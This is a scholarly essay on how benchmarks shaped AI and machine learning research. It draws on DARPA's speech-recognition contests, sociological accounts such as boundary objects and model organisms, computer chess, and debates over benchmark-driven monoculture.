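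McCarthy regretted that the schools talked to each other so little. "We tend to have these separate empires", he said, adding that people who began a discussion soon wanted to go off and work on their own ideas. Their funder, ARPA (now DARPA), did not push them to work together. It gave MIT 2.2 million dollars in 1963 (more than 20 million in 2023 money), then made large yearly grants to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon with few conditions. Feigenbaum recalled meetings at which 20 or 30 grant holders talked science for a few days and helped ARPA plan its next projects. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, the grant holders had an understanding not to embarrass one another in front of programme managers, who lacked the expertise to assess the work and whose information "came from atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

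Koch and Peterson call a field that lacks agreement a protoscience, and compare it to philosophy, in which schools with charismatic leaders develop side by side. In Kuhn's account, researchers of electricity left a similar condition when Franklin produced an achievement that most of them admired. In the 1980s, AI's most successful product was the expert system, a program that applied if-then rules to facts, both entered by hand. Expert systems did well at narrow jobs such as reading mass spectrometry reports, but could make absurd errors outside them. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the information that men cannot have it. Companies had promised far more, and in the late 1980s investors and funders withdrew.

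### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

Speech recognition had lost its reputation earlier. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, published a letter comparing its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Koch and Peterson argue that, apart from one programme in the early 1970s, Pierce's criticism largely ended funders' interest in such work until 1986. Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, therefore had only a small budget when he proposed a competition in 1985. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had not heard before, the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) credits Charles Wayne, who ran the contests, with restarting funding through evaluation.

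The linguist Mark Liberman, who once headed linguistics research at Bell Labs, has described the procedure in several talks. According to *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018), the organisers published a detailed task definition and evaluation plan after consulting researchers. NIST wrote and published the scoring software. Teams received shared data for training and practice, while the organisers held back the final test data. Liberman presents these rules as answers to Pierce's criticisms. Pierce had accused the field of "glamour" and "deceit", and an objective measure with a neutral judge protected against both. He had also complained that the work produced no clear knowledge, so participants had to explain their methods when the results came out.

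Wayne's first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon brought a system based on rules that people had written. The company BBN Technologies brought a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as the sounds in a word, each of which produces certain acoustic signals with certain probabilities. The program estimates these probabilities from transcribed recordings. Given a new recording *A*, it looks for the sequence of words *W* that makes

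*P(A | W) × P(W)*

as large as possible. The first factor is the probability of the recording if someone spoke those words, and the second is the probability that anyone would say them. No step requires a theory of how people understand speech.

BBN's system won narrowly, which surprised everyone involved and could have been a fluke. The next year Wayne invited five more teams, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based one decisively. Koch and Peterson do not report the scores, but they consider the result a turning point because a crude score had settled a choice between approaches that years of debate had not. The score was crude because a program lost as much for hearing "a" instead of "the" as for getting the name of a port wrong.

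The contests settled less than this suggests. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's, recalled that linguists used to dismiss them as "dumb engineering". Computers had been too slow and recordings too scarce to train the models properly. A contest in 1967 might have gone the other way, so the result compared methods only at a given level of computing power and data. It also didn't address how language and thought work, the question that had interested many of the rule-writers. Under DARPA's rules, an AI researcher was an engineer who improved measured performance. Those who accepted that description had a clear answer, and the older dispute no longer hindered their work.

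### One score and many methods

Competitions soon spread from speech to language processing, information retrieval and computer vision, and conferences began to run their own without DARPA or NIST. Over time, papers came to need state-of-the-art results rather than theoretical novelty to get into the major machine learning venues, although such results did not guarantee acceptance. Church and Hestness write that evaluation sections were unusual in language research papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later. Machine learning changed later, and they recall that its main conference, now called NeurIPS, was mostly theoretical until a few years before they wrote.

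Researchers never settled on a best approach during this era, which Koch and Peterson say ended in 2011. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were fashionable in the 1980s and early 1990s, support vector machines from the mid-1990s, and a more flexible kind of Bayesian model in the 2000s, with neural networks competing throughout. Because data and computing power were limited, none of these families scored far above the others. Their supporters could keep their different ideas of what learning is and still report results on the same datasets. This is the best historical case for the view that a benchmark can stand in for theoretical agreement.

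These researchers judged more than accuracy. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked authors for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so favors methods that need few. In 1984 Leslie Valiant had introduced "probably approximately correct" learning, a mathematical theory that also required efficiency. Under this theory, a method must find, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a rule that errs on at most a fraction *ε* of new cases, and the examples and computing time it needs must grow only moderately as *ε* and *δ* shrink. By the 1990s, then, researchers shared some theory, borrowed largely from statistics and the study of computation. It concerned learning from examples, and they could accept it without agreeing about intelligence.

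Koch and Peterson have since revised their paper as *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which still appears to be a preprint. The new abstract describes early AI as a discipline with weak organic evaluation and drops the word "protoscience". In the 2024 subtitle, benchmarking set the stage for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large datasets. Koch and Peterson now argue that a symbiosis between benchmarks and deep learning produced a monoculture. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which these networks excelled, and the networks were so opaque that researchers found it harder to judge them in any other way. If Koch and Peterson are right, benchmarks alone did not displace theory and peer review, which fits the variety of the 1990s and 2000s. *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, a University of Chicago summary of Koch's research, draws the general lesson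 that evaluation steers later work, since what researchers publish and promote affects what they do next.

### Campolo on "normalizing research"

Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, proposes the term "normalizing research" for what benchmarks do in a field whose members disagree. The term alludes to Kuhn, but Campolo thinks that conflict has been the usual condition of AI, and that a calm period like Kuhn's normal science is something people have to keep producing. When a research community accepts one benchmark, its members can work on improving the score and set their theoretical disputes aside. To Campolo, this looks more like a way of keeping the peace among engineers than a way of choosing between paradigms, which is the role an idealised picture of science would give it.

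Campolo draws on the historian Theodore Porter to explain why a field would submit to this. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Porter studied how the US Army Corps of Engineers came to use cost-benefit analysis. The engineers adopted quantitative rules when politicians and rival agencies challenged their judgement, despite having no natural leaning towards such rules, because a fixed calculation is easier to defend than an expert's opinion. Speech researchers after Pierce's letter were similarly weak and distrusted, and a test score gave their funders something to show. The abstract of a 2011 talk at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) likewise describes DARPA's common tasks as beginning in "an attempt to ensure against fraud".

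Porter's account explains why researchers gave in to testing, but not why they came to like it. Many were disgruntled at first, and one complained that it was "like being in first grade again". But according to Church, they ended up testing themselves every hour. Scoring was automatic and the software was public, so they could change a program and see at once whether it had improved. Liberman compares this to gambling and calls it addictive. By this account, many groups joined without funding because taking part in the culture had become valuable in itself. Campolo argues that a discipline imposed from outside became a source of motivation.

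The evidence for this change of heart is thin. Church and Campolo both take the story from Liberman, whom Koch and Peterson also thank for a detailed history of the field. Liberman works at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes many of the datasets. None of these authors reports a survey of participants or a count of the unfunded groups that joined. Campolo presents the idea as a hypothesis for others to develop.

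Campolo's second hypothesis, "extrapolation", concerns how people see progress over time. Eighteenth-century writers described "the present state of the art" in subjects such as navigation, and machine learning researchers now use the acronym SOTA. When a benchmark saturates, researchers design a harder one that leaves more room for improvement. For this reason, SuperGLUE followed GLUE, which averages scores on nine language tasks into one. The new scores measure something different from the old ones, but people read the succession of leaders as steady progress and expect it to continue. Koch and Peterson see less continuity in the same curves. They treat small gains as normal science and a sudden jump as a sign of a major innovation.

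### Hardt on the one rule

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt takes this view furthest. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a director, Hardt reduces the method to splitting the data in two. Anything goes on the training set, and researchers rank their models on the test set. "Anything goes" was the slogan of the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who denied that science has a fixed method. For Hardt, a researcher may start from neuroscience, statistics or a lucky guess, and colleagues need not care which. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's department at the institute, describes the benchmark as the only mechanism that moderates the community's scientific activity, and Hardt (2024), in *The emerging science of benchmarks*, calls benchmarks the keystone that holds the community together. Freiesleben and Zezulka, citing Hardt, write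 of an "iron rule" that a new algorithm is justified only if it beats the state of the art.

This overstates the position before 2012, when reviewers also cared about theory and efficiency. It describes more recent practice better, but it raises a problem that Koch and Peterson hardly discuss. A rule for settling disputes is useful only if it settles them correctly, and by the standards of statistics this one should not. Textbooks tell researchers to keep the test set hidden and use it once, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and scored themselves on it repeatedly. Suppose a thousand methods would each get 90 per cent right in the long run, and all are tested on the same 10,000 images. Chance moves a single score by about 0.3 percentage points either way, but if the methods' errors are independent, the highest score will probably be about 91 per cent. Researchers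 would then rank that method first, although it is no better than the others.

Hardt argues that benchmark scores do mislead, but the rankings mostly hold. Researchers at the institute built a dataset called ImageNot to differ as much as possible from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They matched only its size and number of classes, and used noisy pictures from the web instead of carefully checked ones. When they trained the best-known image models of the period on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar margin. Accuracy figures, by contrast, do not carry over even between similar datasets. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026, following a 2025 version), Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

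ImageNot is good evidence that the rule picked real winners among image models. It is weaker evidence about disputes between schools, because the experiment used well-known architectures of the deep learning period, most of them closely related. Rankings may also become less stable when a benchmark combines many tasks, as those for language models now do. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average position on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads. Then two weak models are added, which lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's positions are now first, first and fourth, while B's are second, second and first, so B leads. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way. Researchers therefore have to agree on how to combine the tasks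 before they can use the score to agree on a winner.

### Why these benchmarks and not others

Campolo concedes that results cannot explain how a community chose its benchmark. They can explain which methods people adopt once everyone runs the same test. Theory does little to explain the choice either. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) observe in *fairness and machine learning* that people do not create datasets according to a clear theoretical framework, or to test a particular scientific hypothesis. For speech, Koch and Peterson attribute the choice to DARPA, which selected the problem for its military and commercial value and divided it into tasks. Liberman remarks that the organisers consulted researchers, which qualifies this account, but DARPA still decided that the subject would be speech.

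Liberman's explanation of why the tests caught on predicts that benchmarks that spread will have automatic scoring, public software and data that anyone can reuse, because these make the hourly testing possible. But many benchmarks with these features remain obscure, so the features can't explain why any particular one succeeded.

Information retrieval is a useful comparison because its researchers had shared tests long before AI's funding crisis. Church and Hestness trace them to the 1960s. NIST's *shared data and community evaluations* describes an early collection with 200 queries, whose makers wanted to know whether to index articles with a fixed vocabulary or with the words of their abstracts. The collection was a sensation because it gave researchers a common benchmark. This fits the idea that people adopt benchmarks to settle disagreements, but it fits Porter's story less well, since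 these accounts don't describe a distrustful funder forcing the collection on librarians and computer scientists.

Benchmarks also existed in pattern recognition, a field close to AI, while AI was divided into separate schools. By Hardt's chronology they appeared there in the late 1950s, saw some use in the 1960s, lay dormant through the 1970s and became popular in the late 1980s. So a field can have benchmarks available and remain divided. McCarthy's plea for more rigorous evaluation in a presidential address of 1984 did not unite the schools either, so something else had to change before researchers would accept a common test.

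### What the money did

Money is the obvious possible reason for researchers to have accepted a shared score. Under Sears's plan the winner got the grant, and the contests began when researchers had few other sources of funding. Church and Hestness write that no other sort of programme could have obtained funding at the time, at least in America. If so, some researchers may have accepted the score as a condition of funding, without believing that it measured progress. Elham Tabassi, an official at NIST, told Koch and Peterson that technology advances when a lot of money supports one clear application and a well-formulated challenge.

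But ARPA had also spent heavily from the 1960s, and its money had helped to keep the schools apart. In the second period, its funding came with a public score and a requirement to share methods. This comparison is the strongest reason to think that the form of evaluation mattered as well as the funding. However, it can't fully separate the effect of evaluation from the growth of computing power and datasets over the same years, both of which the winning statistical methods needed.

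The other evidence that researchers wanted more than grants is that unfunded groups joined. They may have joined for the culture, as Liberman believes. They may also have joined for the data, which few groups could have afforded to collect, or in the hope of a grant later. Liberman and Wayne, the two people best placed to know, do not try to separate these causes. Interactive AI Magazine's preview of their article lists strong multiyear funding, quantitative objectives and the common task method among the reasons for DARPA's success in language technology, along with larger datasets and rapidly increasing computing power.

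## The view that a benchmark is shared equipment that needs little agreement

Researchers joined DARPA's speech contests for a mixture of reasons, which fits the view of several sociologists and philosophers of science. They explain research communities by the materials and routines that members share, and argue that people can share these while disagreeing about theory and even about the purpose of the work. Their main cases are a museum, cancer research and laboratory organisms such as the fruit fly. The historian Nathan Ensmenger has studied the use of chess in artificial intelligence, which is much closer to a benchmark.

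### Collectors, trappers and a theorist

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908 and chose the naturalist Joseph Grinnell as its first director. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied how the museum worked until Grinnell's death in 1939. The people it depended on wanted different things. Grinnell hoped to show how changes in the environment drive natural selection, so he needed exact records of which animals lived where. Alexander wanted a record of California's wildlife before farms and towns displaced it, and her letters show little concern with the content of Grinnell's theories. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and wanted to contribute to science. Trappers wanted money, and Alexander complained that it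 was next to impossible to get one to kill an animal without breaking its skull. The university's administrators valued the museum for Alexander's funding and the prestige it brought.

Star and Griesemer give two reasons why these people could work together. One is that Grinnell standardised the methods. Collectors had to number every specimen from an expedition in a single series, note the altitude and county, write full notes even when the information seemed useless, and punctuate carefully. An amateur could follow these rules without knowing any evolutionary theory, because they covered only how to collect, and people could collect for different reasons.

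The other reason is what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which several groups use and which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" while keeping an identity that everybody recognises. People define them loosely when they use them together and more tightly in their own work. For example, the collectors' maps of California showed campsites and trails, while the biologists filled the same outline with "life zones", an ecological concept. Star and Griesemer list three other types: repositories, such as a library or the museum itself, from which people can take what they need; ideal types, such as the concept of a species, which describes no single animal exactly; and standardised forms, like the one collectors filled in for each catch. A benchmark's dataset most resembles a repository, and its scoring software does roughly the job of the collectors' form.

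Star and Griesemer conclude that cooperation does not require consensus. Their case supports a weaker claim, since many of the participants wanted to preserve California's nature, and those who did not share that goal took payment instead. Everyone also came to agree on keeping specimens intact and well labelled. As Star and Griesemer acknowledge, the surviving records cover Grinnell and Alexander in much more detail than the collectors and trappers, so some disagreements may have gone unrecorded.

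They add that a protocol is sure to fail if it simply imposes one group's vision on the rest. DARPA, as a funder, pressed its contests on reluctant researchers, yet the contests spread widely. This is hard to reconcile with the claim unless the organisers' consultation of researchers counts as real negotiation.

The term "boundary object" lost some of its content as it became popular. Star objected in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010) that most users of the term had focused on how different groups interpret the same object, and had neglected how people organise work around it and move back and forth between its loose shared form and their own tailored versions. Star also warned that the concept is not useful at every scale. By Star's standard, a benchmark whose scores researchers and journalists read differently is a boundary object only if the groups also have some working arrangement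 for using it.

### Doable problems and standardized packages

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, cancer researchers from many specialties turned to the same approach, based on the theory that normal cells contain genes that can turn into cancer-causing genes, or oncogenes. The US National Institutes of Health counted 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. For *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, Fujimura (1988) interviewed scientists, students, administrators and company managers, and observed laboratories, to find out why so many people adopted the approach so quickly.

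Part of the explanation is that scientists need what Fujimura calls doable problems. Researchers can investigate such a problem with existing techniques, their laboratory has or can easily get the necessary resources, and the results will satisfy an audience that matters to them, such as a funder or a journal. An important question may fail any of these conditions. One tumour virologist told Fujimura that funders would reject anyone who warned them not to expect progress within five years.

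The oncogene researchers supplied doable problems through a "standardized package", which combined their theory with recombinant DNA techniques for isolating, copying and joining pieces of DNA. These techniques had once demanded great skill, but by the early 1980s companies sold the materials by mail and manuals gave the procedures as recipes. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for a method of reading DNA sequences, described a student with no experience of such work who read about 1,000 bases, the units of DNA, in seven months. Oncogene researchers also gave away their probes, pieces of DNA that find a particular gene. One laboratory received so many requests that it gave its stock to a non-profit collection, which charged only for maintenance and shipping. Newcomers could then use the theory to decide which gene to look at and how to interpret what they found.

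People accepted the package for different reasons. Tumour virologists had received heavy criticism because their work had yielded little about human cancer, and oncogenes gave them a way to study it. Molecular biologists, who had played little part in cancer research, gained a way to enter the field. The director of the National Cancer Institute used oncogenes to justify almost $1 billion of earlier spending on viruses, and found them easier to explain to Congress than molecular genetics. Students got quick publications and skills that employers wanted. Fujimura judged that by 1984 newcomers were joining mainly because so many others had.

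Fujimura compares the production of doable problems to Kuhn's normal science. But a package requires more agreement than the museum did, because it includes a theory, and Fujimura describes molecular biologists as having imposed their definition of cancer on much of the field. The agreement a benchmark requires falls between the two. MNIST leaves open how a program should read a digit but fixes what counts as reading one correctly. It also makes problems doable in Fujimura's sense, because a student with a public dataset, free scoring software and a conference that welcomes better scores can meet all three conditions on the first day if the computing is affordable.

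### Repertoires

Ankeny and Leonelli (2016), in *Repertoires*, offer the most general version of this approach, as an alternative to Kuhn's paradigm. They object that paradigms change only in dramatic shifts, while techniques and methods change all the time, and that a paradigm excludes its rivals, although researchers often use several approaches at once. They also think the concept gives theory too much importance. Kuhn's disciplinary matrix does include more than theory, but they want an account in which funding, institutions and publicity matter as much as concepts do.

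Their replacement is the repertoire, a well-aligned combination of skills, behaviour, materials, ideas and social arrangements that a group can use to do a certain kind of research, and that other groups can learn. They take the word from the performing arts. A jazz musician has to know the tunes and what to do with them, and each performance is different but still recognisable. They also compare a repertoire to a franchise, because newcomers can adopt a tested way of organising the work instead of inventing their own.

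Research on model organisms is their main example. A handful of species, including the fruit fly, a nematode worm, the zebrafish, budding yeast and the small weed *Arabidopsis*, have dominated experimental molecular biology for decades. They are cheap and easy to keep, but Ankeny and Leonelli deny that they are objectively the best species to study. In their account, advocates persuaded colleagues and governments that repeated work on the same organism would let people share results across disciplines. The communities then developed several things that depended on one another:

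- the idea that a species can serve as a "model system", and a set of questions to ask about it
- long-term public funding, especially from the US and British governments, for research without immediate applications
- a norm of sharing data and techniques before publication
- stock centres that supply standard specimens
- databases that hold published and unpublished results in a common format

Without public money for the stock centres and databases, sharing would have taken up too much of each laboratory's time. The founders of the *Arabidopsis* community borrowed parts of this arrangement from worm researchers and planned from the start for their community to last. Carrying out the plan took two generations of researchers.

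If benchmarks resemble model organisms, the test is only one part of what holds a community together. DARPA's contests also had funding, a neutral judge and shared data, and other fields that adopted such contests copied much of this arrangement along with the idea of a score. Sim's advice about champions, workshops and laboratory work covers similar elements, although Sim expected a community to have a paradigm for its benchmark to express. Ankeny and Leonelli do not require a paradigm, and they think the same people can work with several repertoires at once.

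### Chess as the fruit fly of artificial intelligence

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of expensive computer time on chess by calling it the "drosophila" of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly used in genetics. Others took up the comparison, but Ensmenger (2011) takes it more seriously in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* Historians of genetics have shown that the choice of the fly favoured some questions, such as how parents pass on traits, and led biologists to neglect others, such as how embryos develop. Ensmenger asks whether the choice of chess had a similar effect.

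Early researchers said they chose chess because it has exact rules and a clear goal, but draughts, Nim and Go have these too. Ensmenger argues that chess also had ready-made equipment. Players had long recorded their games in a standard notation, so researchers could test programs on past matches, openings and puzzles. Tournaments had procedures for settling disputes, and a rating system gave each player a number. Chess players had built this equipment for their own enjoyment, and AI researchers took it over. In the West, chess was also far better known than Go, and people saw it as a sign of general intelligence. Many early programmers played chess, and employers looked for chess players when hiring.

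Chess also suited one method particularly well. An average game has about 84 turns with about 38 legal moves at each, which gives 38⁸⁴, or more than 10¹³⁰, possible sequences, far too many to examine. In 1950 Claude Shannon proposed two ways around this. A "Type-A" program looks a fixed number of turns ahead, while a "Type-B" program follows only the promising lines, as good human players do. Shannon preferred Type B but gave details only for Type A, which uses the minimax rule. The program scores each position it reaches, for instance by counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, with high totals favouring White and low ones Black. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move.

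Suppose White has two moves. Black can answer the first in ways that lead to positions worth +3 or −2 to White, and the second in ways that lead to +1 or 0. Black would pick the lower number in each case, so the first move is worth −2 and the second 0. White plays the second, even though the first could have led to the best position.

Shannon expected Type A chess programs, which search every move to a fixed depth, to be slow and weak. But they were easy to write and modify, and they improved automatically with every faster computer. Programmers could enter them in tournaments and show progress every year. After the minimax program Chess 4.0 won the first championships of the Association for Computing Machinery in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned Type B programs, which search only the promising moves.

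By then a community had formed around the tournaments. In 1967 MacHack Six, from MIT, became the first program to beat a person in official tournament play, and by 1977 enthusiasts had set up the International Computer Chess Association. Hobbyists shared code, and Peter Jennings's version of Microchess for home computers became the first home-computer program to sell more than 50,000 copies.

This community worked on searching further ahead and scoring positions. It had much less reason to study how people choose a move, though Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had argued in 1958 that a program should make good moves for the right reasons. Psychologists found that human players seldom look more than one or two moves ahead and rely on recognising patterns, but this finding did not help anyone who wanted to win a computer tournament. In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry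 Kasparov, John McCarthy compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if geneticists had concentrated on racing fruit flies and produced mainly "very fast fruit flies".

Ensmenger mostly blames minimax and the tournaments for this, rather than chess itself. The later history of Go supports that judgement. In 2011 the best Go programs were still no better than advanced amateurs, because the game has too many possible moves for brute-force search, and some researchers hoped Go would lead them to more general methods. The Computer History Museum treats AlphaGo's later victory as an example of the rise of deep learning. Both games have a simple measure of success, so the measure alone cannot explain why the chess community settled on a narrow method. It also mattered that an easy, specialised method was enough to win at chess.

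### Who used chess, and for what

Tournament chess fits the definition of a benchmark fairly well. The task was winning games, the scores were ratings and results, and programmers accepted them as a way to compare programs. An article in Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, proposed chess as a general measure of how far AI was from its goals. Ensmenger's history shows that chess served many different purposes.

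| Group | What they used computer chess for |
|---|---|
| AI researchers | Testing search methods, and showing steady progress when a critical British report led to funding cuts in the 1970s |
| Prize givers | Setting a public goal: from 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion |
| IBM | Staging a well-publicised match, after spending millions on a machine that it dismantled soon afterwards |
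| Hobbyists and software sellers | Recreation and income on home computers |
| Journalists and the public | A contest between people and machines, or between Americans and Soviets |

Reviewers hardly appear in this history because tournaments settled which program was better. In machine learning they would need their own row, because many came to use benchmark scores when deciding what to publish.

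These groups all accepted the result of a game and needed to agree on little else. Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter concluded instead from Deep Blue's success that chess does not require thought. In Koch and Peterson's account, the speech contests required more agreement, because researchers had to accept the score as the way to choose between their methods.

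Using the same test did not oblige anyone to share what they learned, however. IBM never explained Deep Blue's workings to other researchers' satisfaction, so they could learn less from the most famous result in their field than from many amateur programs. Chess tournaments had no rule like DARPA's that could make a company explain its methods once large prizes and publicity were involved.

### Explaining cohesion and predicting it

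One objection to all these accounts is that they describe how a community holds together but don't predict when a shared object will produce one, so they give little help in judging which of two new benchmarks will unite a field. The museum, the oncogene package and computer chess had all attracted many people before anyone wrote about them, and almost anything that several groups use looks like a boundary object in retrospect. The idea of alignment is also circular if the only evidence that the parts of a repertoire fit together is that the community lasted.

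These writers differ in how much they claim to explain. Star and Griesemer call their discussion "suggestive rather than conclusive". Fujimura says that whether standardized packages matter in other bandwagons is an empirical question, and asks for comparative studies. Ankeny and Leonelli go further and call the repertoire an explanatory notion as well as a descriptive one, which can show why some communities outlast others. In their view, European physicists at CERN found the Higgs boson because they aligned their research with funding and institutional requirements, while an American attempt to build a comparable collider failed for lack of such alignment.

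The mouse is their most useful example of an organism that failed to unite its researchers. Far more researchers work on mice than on any of the other organisms, and they have made important contributions to medicine. But most of the work in recent decades took place in private facilities, under strict regulation and intellectual property rules, so researchers could not establish the freely accessible stock centres and databases that united the fly and worm communities. Some still complain that poor coordination makes it hard to compare results. An observer could have checked who owned the mice and what they cost before seeing whether a community formed, so this explanation is not circular.

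Other philosophers doubt that repertoires explain this much. Dietrich and Crowe (2018) argue in *Repertoires and the Problem of Piecemeal Change* that the components of a repertoire change one at a time, that a whole repertoire seldom survives intact, and that successful research can continue without the same components. If they are right, it is hard to say which parts a community cannot do without. Ankeny and Leonelli also expect variation, but do not say how much a repertoire can change before it becomes a different one. Sample (2016) argues in *Silent Performances* that the framework, though meant to go beyond Kuhn, still describes science from the inside and leaves out parts of its wider setting.

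The cases suggest some testable predictions. A benchmark should be more likely to unite researchers if outsiders can obtain it cheaply, if ordinary laboratories can run it with the equipment they have, if a sponsor or employer values the results, and if users have to share their methods. None of these authors made such a prediction about a new benchmark and then checked it. A check would have to look beyond popularity, because thousands of people may use the same benchmark, as they use the mouse, without forming a community.

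## The view that benchmarks narrow what a community asks

Computer chess attracted a large community that had little reason to study how people choose their moves. Critics of benchmarking think something similar has happened to machine learning as a whole. Most accept that shared tests helped the field advance quickly, and few want to abolish them. But they argue that when one measure determines what counts as good work, researchers gradually give up questions it cannot score, perhaps without noticing.

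### How one measure leads to one method

Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with farming, where growing a single crop can give very high yields but reduces variety. They argue that researchers once weighed accuracy alongside other values, such as using little data and having mathematical guarantees. Large neural networks do badly on these other values. They need huge datasets and a great deal of electricity, and people struggle to explain their answers. But they are very accurate, so researchers who count only accuracy can treat each larger network as progress, while those who weigh several values see a trade-off.

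Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht complained about this trade-off in 2017, when the NeurIPS conference gave them an award for a paper from ten years earlier. They recalled that the conference's "rigor police" had once kept them honest about the mathematics of their algorithm, and they compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun replied that sticking to methods because one has a theory of them is like looking for car keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else. A critic of benchmarks could apply the same comparison to them, since a benchmark also measures only part of what researchers might study.

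Suppose a doctoral student needs publications within two years, and the leading method scores 90 per cent on a benchmark. The student has a fair chance of reaching 90.3 per cent, a new state of the art, by adjusting that method. An unfamiliar approach might reach only 80 per cent at first, and its promise would be hard to show in a table of scores. Koch and Peterson conclude that the safest choice for the student's career is to start from the leading method and improve it slightly, using as few resources as possible. This is true even if everyone in the field privately wishes someone else would try something new.

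Money then reinforces the choice. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Its design was nearly the same as a network LeCun had built in 1989, but its makers trained it on graphics processors, which let them increase the number of parameters from about 10,000 to 60 million. Companies with large amounts of data and computing power now had an obvious way to get better scores. Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI in 2022, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the easiest path because some improvement was "guaranteed", whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough. University researchers came to rely on the same companies for grants, data and computing, so the companies' preferences influenced their work too.

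These steps form a loop, because the more money goes into the leading method, the harder it is to beat and the more sensible it becomes to work on it. But the loop only forms when a method's scores rise reliably with spending. Researchers had used benchmarks for some twenty years before 2012 without settling on a single approach, so the argument does not imply that every benchmark will produce a monoculture. Koch and Peterson treat AI's success as a serious challenge to the belief that science needs free exploration to progress. They do not call AI's monoculture a failure, and they think nobody can say whether monocultures are better or worse than basic science at producing knowledge.

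### Fast progress where there is a score

The statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, takes a much more favourable view of the same habits. He attributes the rapid progress of machine learning to "frictionless reproducibility", in which researchers share their data, share code that lets others rerun the whole experiment, and compete on a challenge with a public score. With all three practices, a researcher can repeat a rival's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and post the result, and the rival can do the same.

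Donoho argues that progress slows if any of the three is missing. Without a challenge, people may share everything and still have no common task to improve on. Without shared code, they learn who won but cannot build on the winning method. Donoho cites the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films customers would like, and adds that some DARPA contests also let entrants keep their methods confidential. He is partly replying to people who fear that a few large companies have a secret advantage in AI. He argues that the advantage comes from open sharing, which any field that works with data can adopt.

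Still, Donoho concedes a good deal to the critics. Statisticians used to hold looser data challenges, in which a participant might offer a revealing way of looking at a dataset or a new idea for using it. Donoho calls the format that replaced these in the 1980s "radical in its clarity and simplicity, but also in its narrowness of focus". He also writes in the abstract that the move to frictionless reproducibility "erases memories of much that came before".

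In his discussion of Donoho's essay, Recht compares machine learning practice to a genetic algorithm on a massive scale, which "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible and ignores those where it isn't". A genetic algorithm is a program that makes many small variations on its current solutions and keeps those that score best. Hill climbing means always moving to a slightly higher score. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) quote this central remark in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML that makes the critical case at length. Recht's was one of 16 discussions that the journal published with the essay, according to a list in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024).

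Donoho and Recht can both be right. If sharing and competition make scored problems much faster to work on, other problems become less attractive even though they are no harder than before. A student who could publish three papers on a benchmark in the time it takes to clarify one vague question has a reason to choose the benchmark, even if no one discourages work on the question.

### Values in the choice of test

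Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that benchmark scores favour one side even among the methods researchers do compare. They study "model types", families of methods such as neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines. Researchers who commit to a family expect its success on one problem to carry over to others, and work on extending it to the tasks it does badly. When it fails, they may blame a shortage of data or computing power, much as scientists in Kuhn's account blame the person who cannot solve a puzzle before they blame the paradigm.

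Different families of methods work best under different conditions. Suppose that with 1,000 training examples method A is right 80 per cent of the time and method B 70 per cent, while with a million examples A is right 85 per cent of the time and B 95 per cent. A hospital with records of 1,000 patients should choose A. But B will rightly win a contest with a million examples, and researchers who follow the contest will focus on B.

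Dotan and Milli think that ImageNet narrowed what image recognition researchers asked. In 2010, the field's established contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 classes and 19,737 images, while ImageNet's had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images. When AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, its error rate was 16.4 per cent, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. But neural networks from one Swiss laboratory had already won four computer vision contests in the preceding sixteen months and attracted little attention. Dotan and Milli infer that the ImageNet result changed what researchers meant by progress as well as which method they preferred. Researchers came to judge methods by how they performed with plentiful data and computing, the conditions that suit neural networks best. AlexNet's creators wrote that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster processors and bigger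 datasets.

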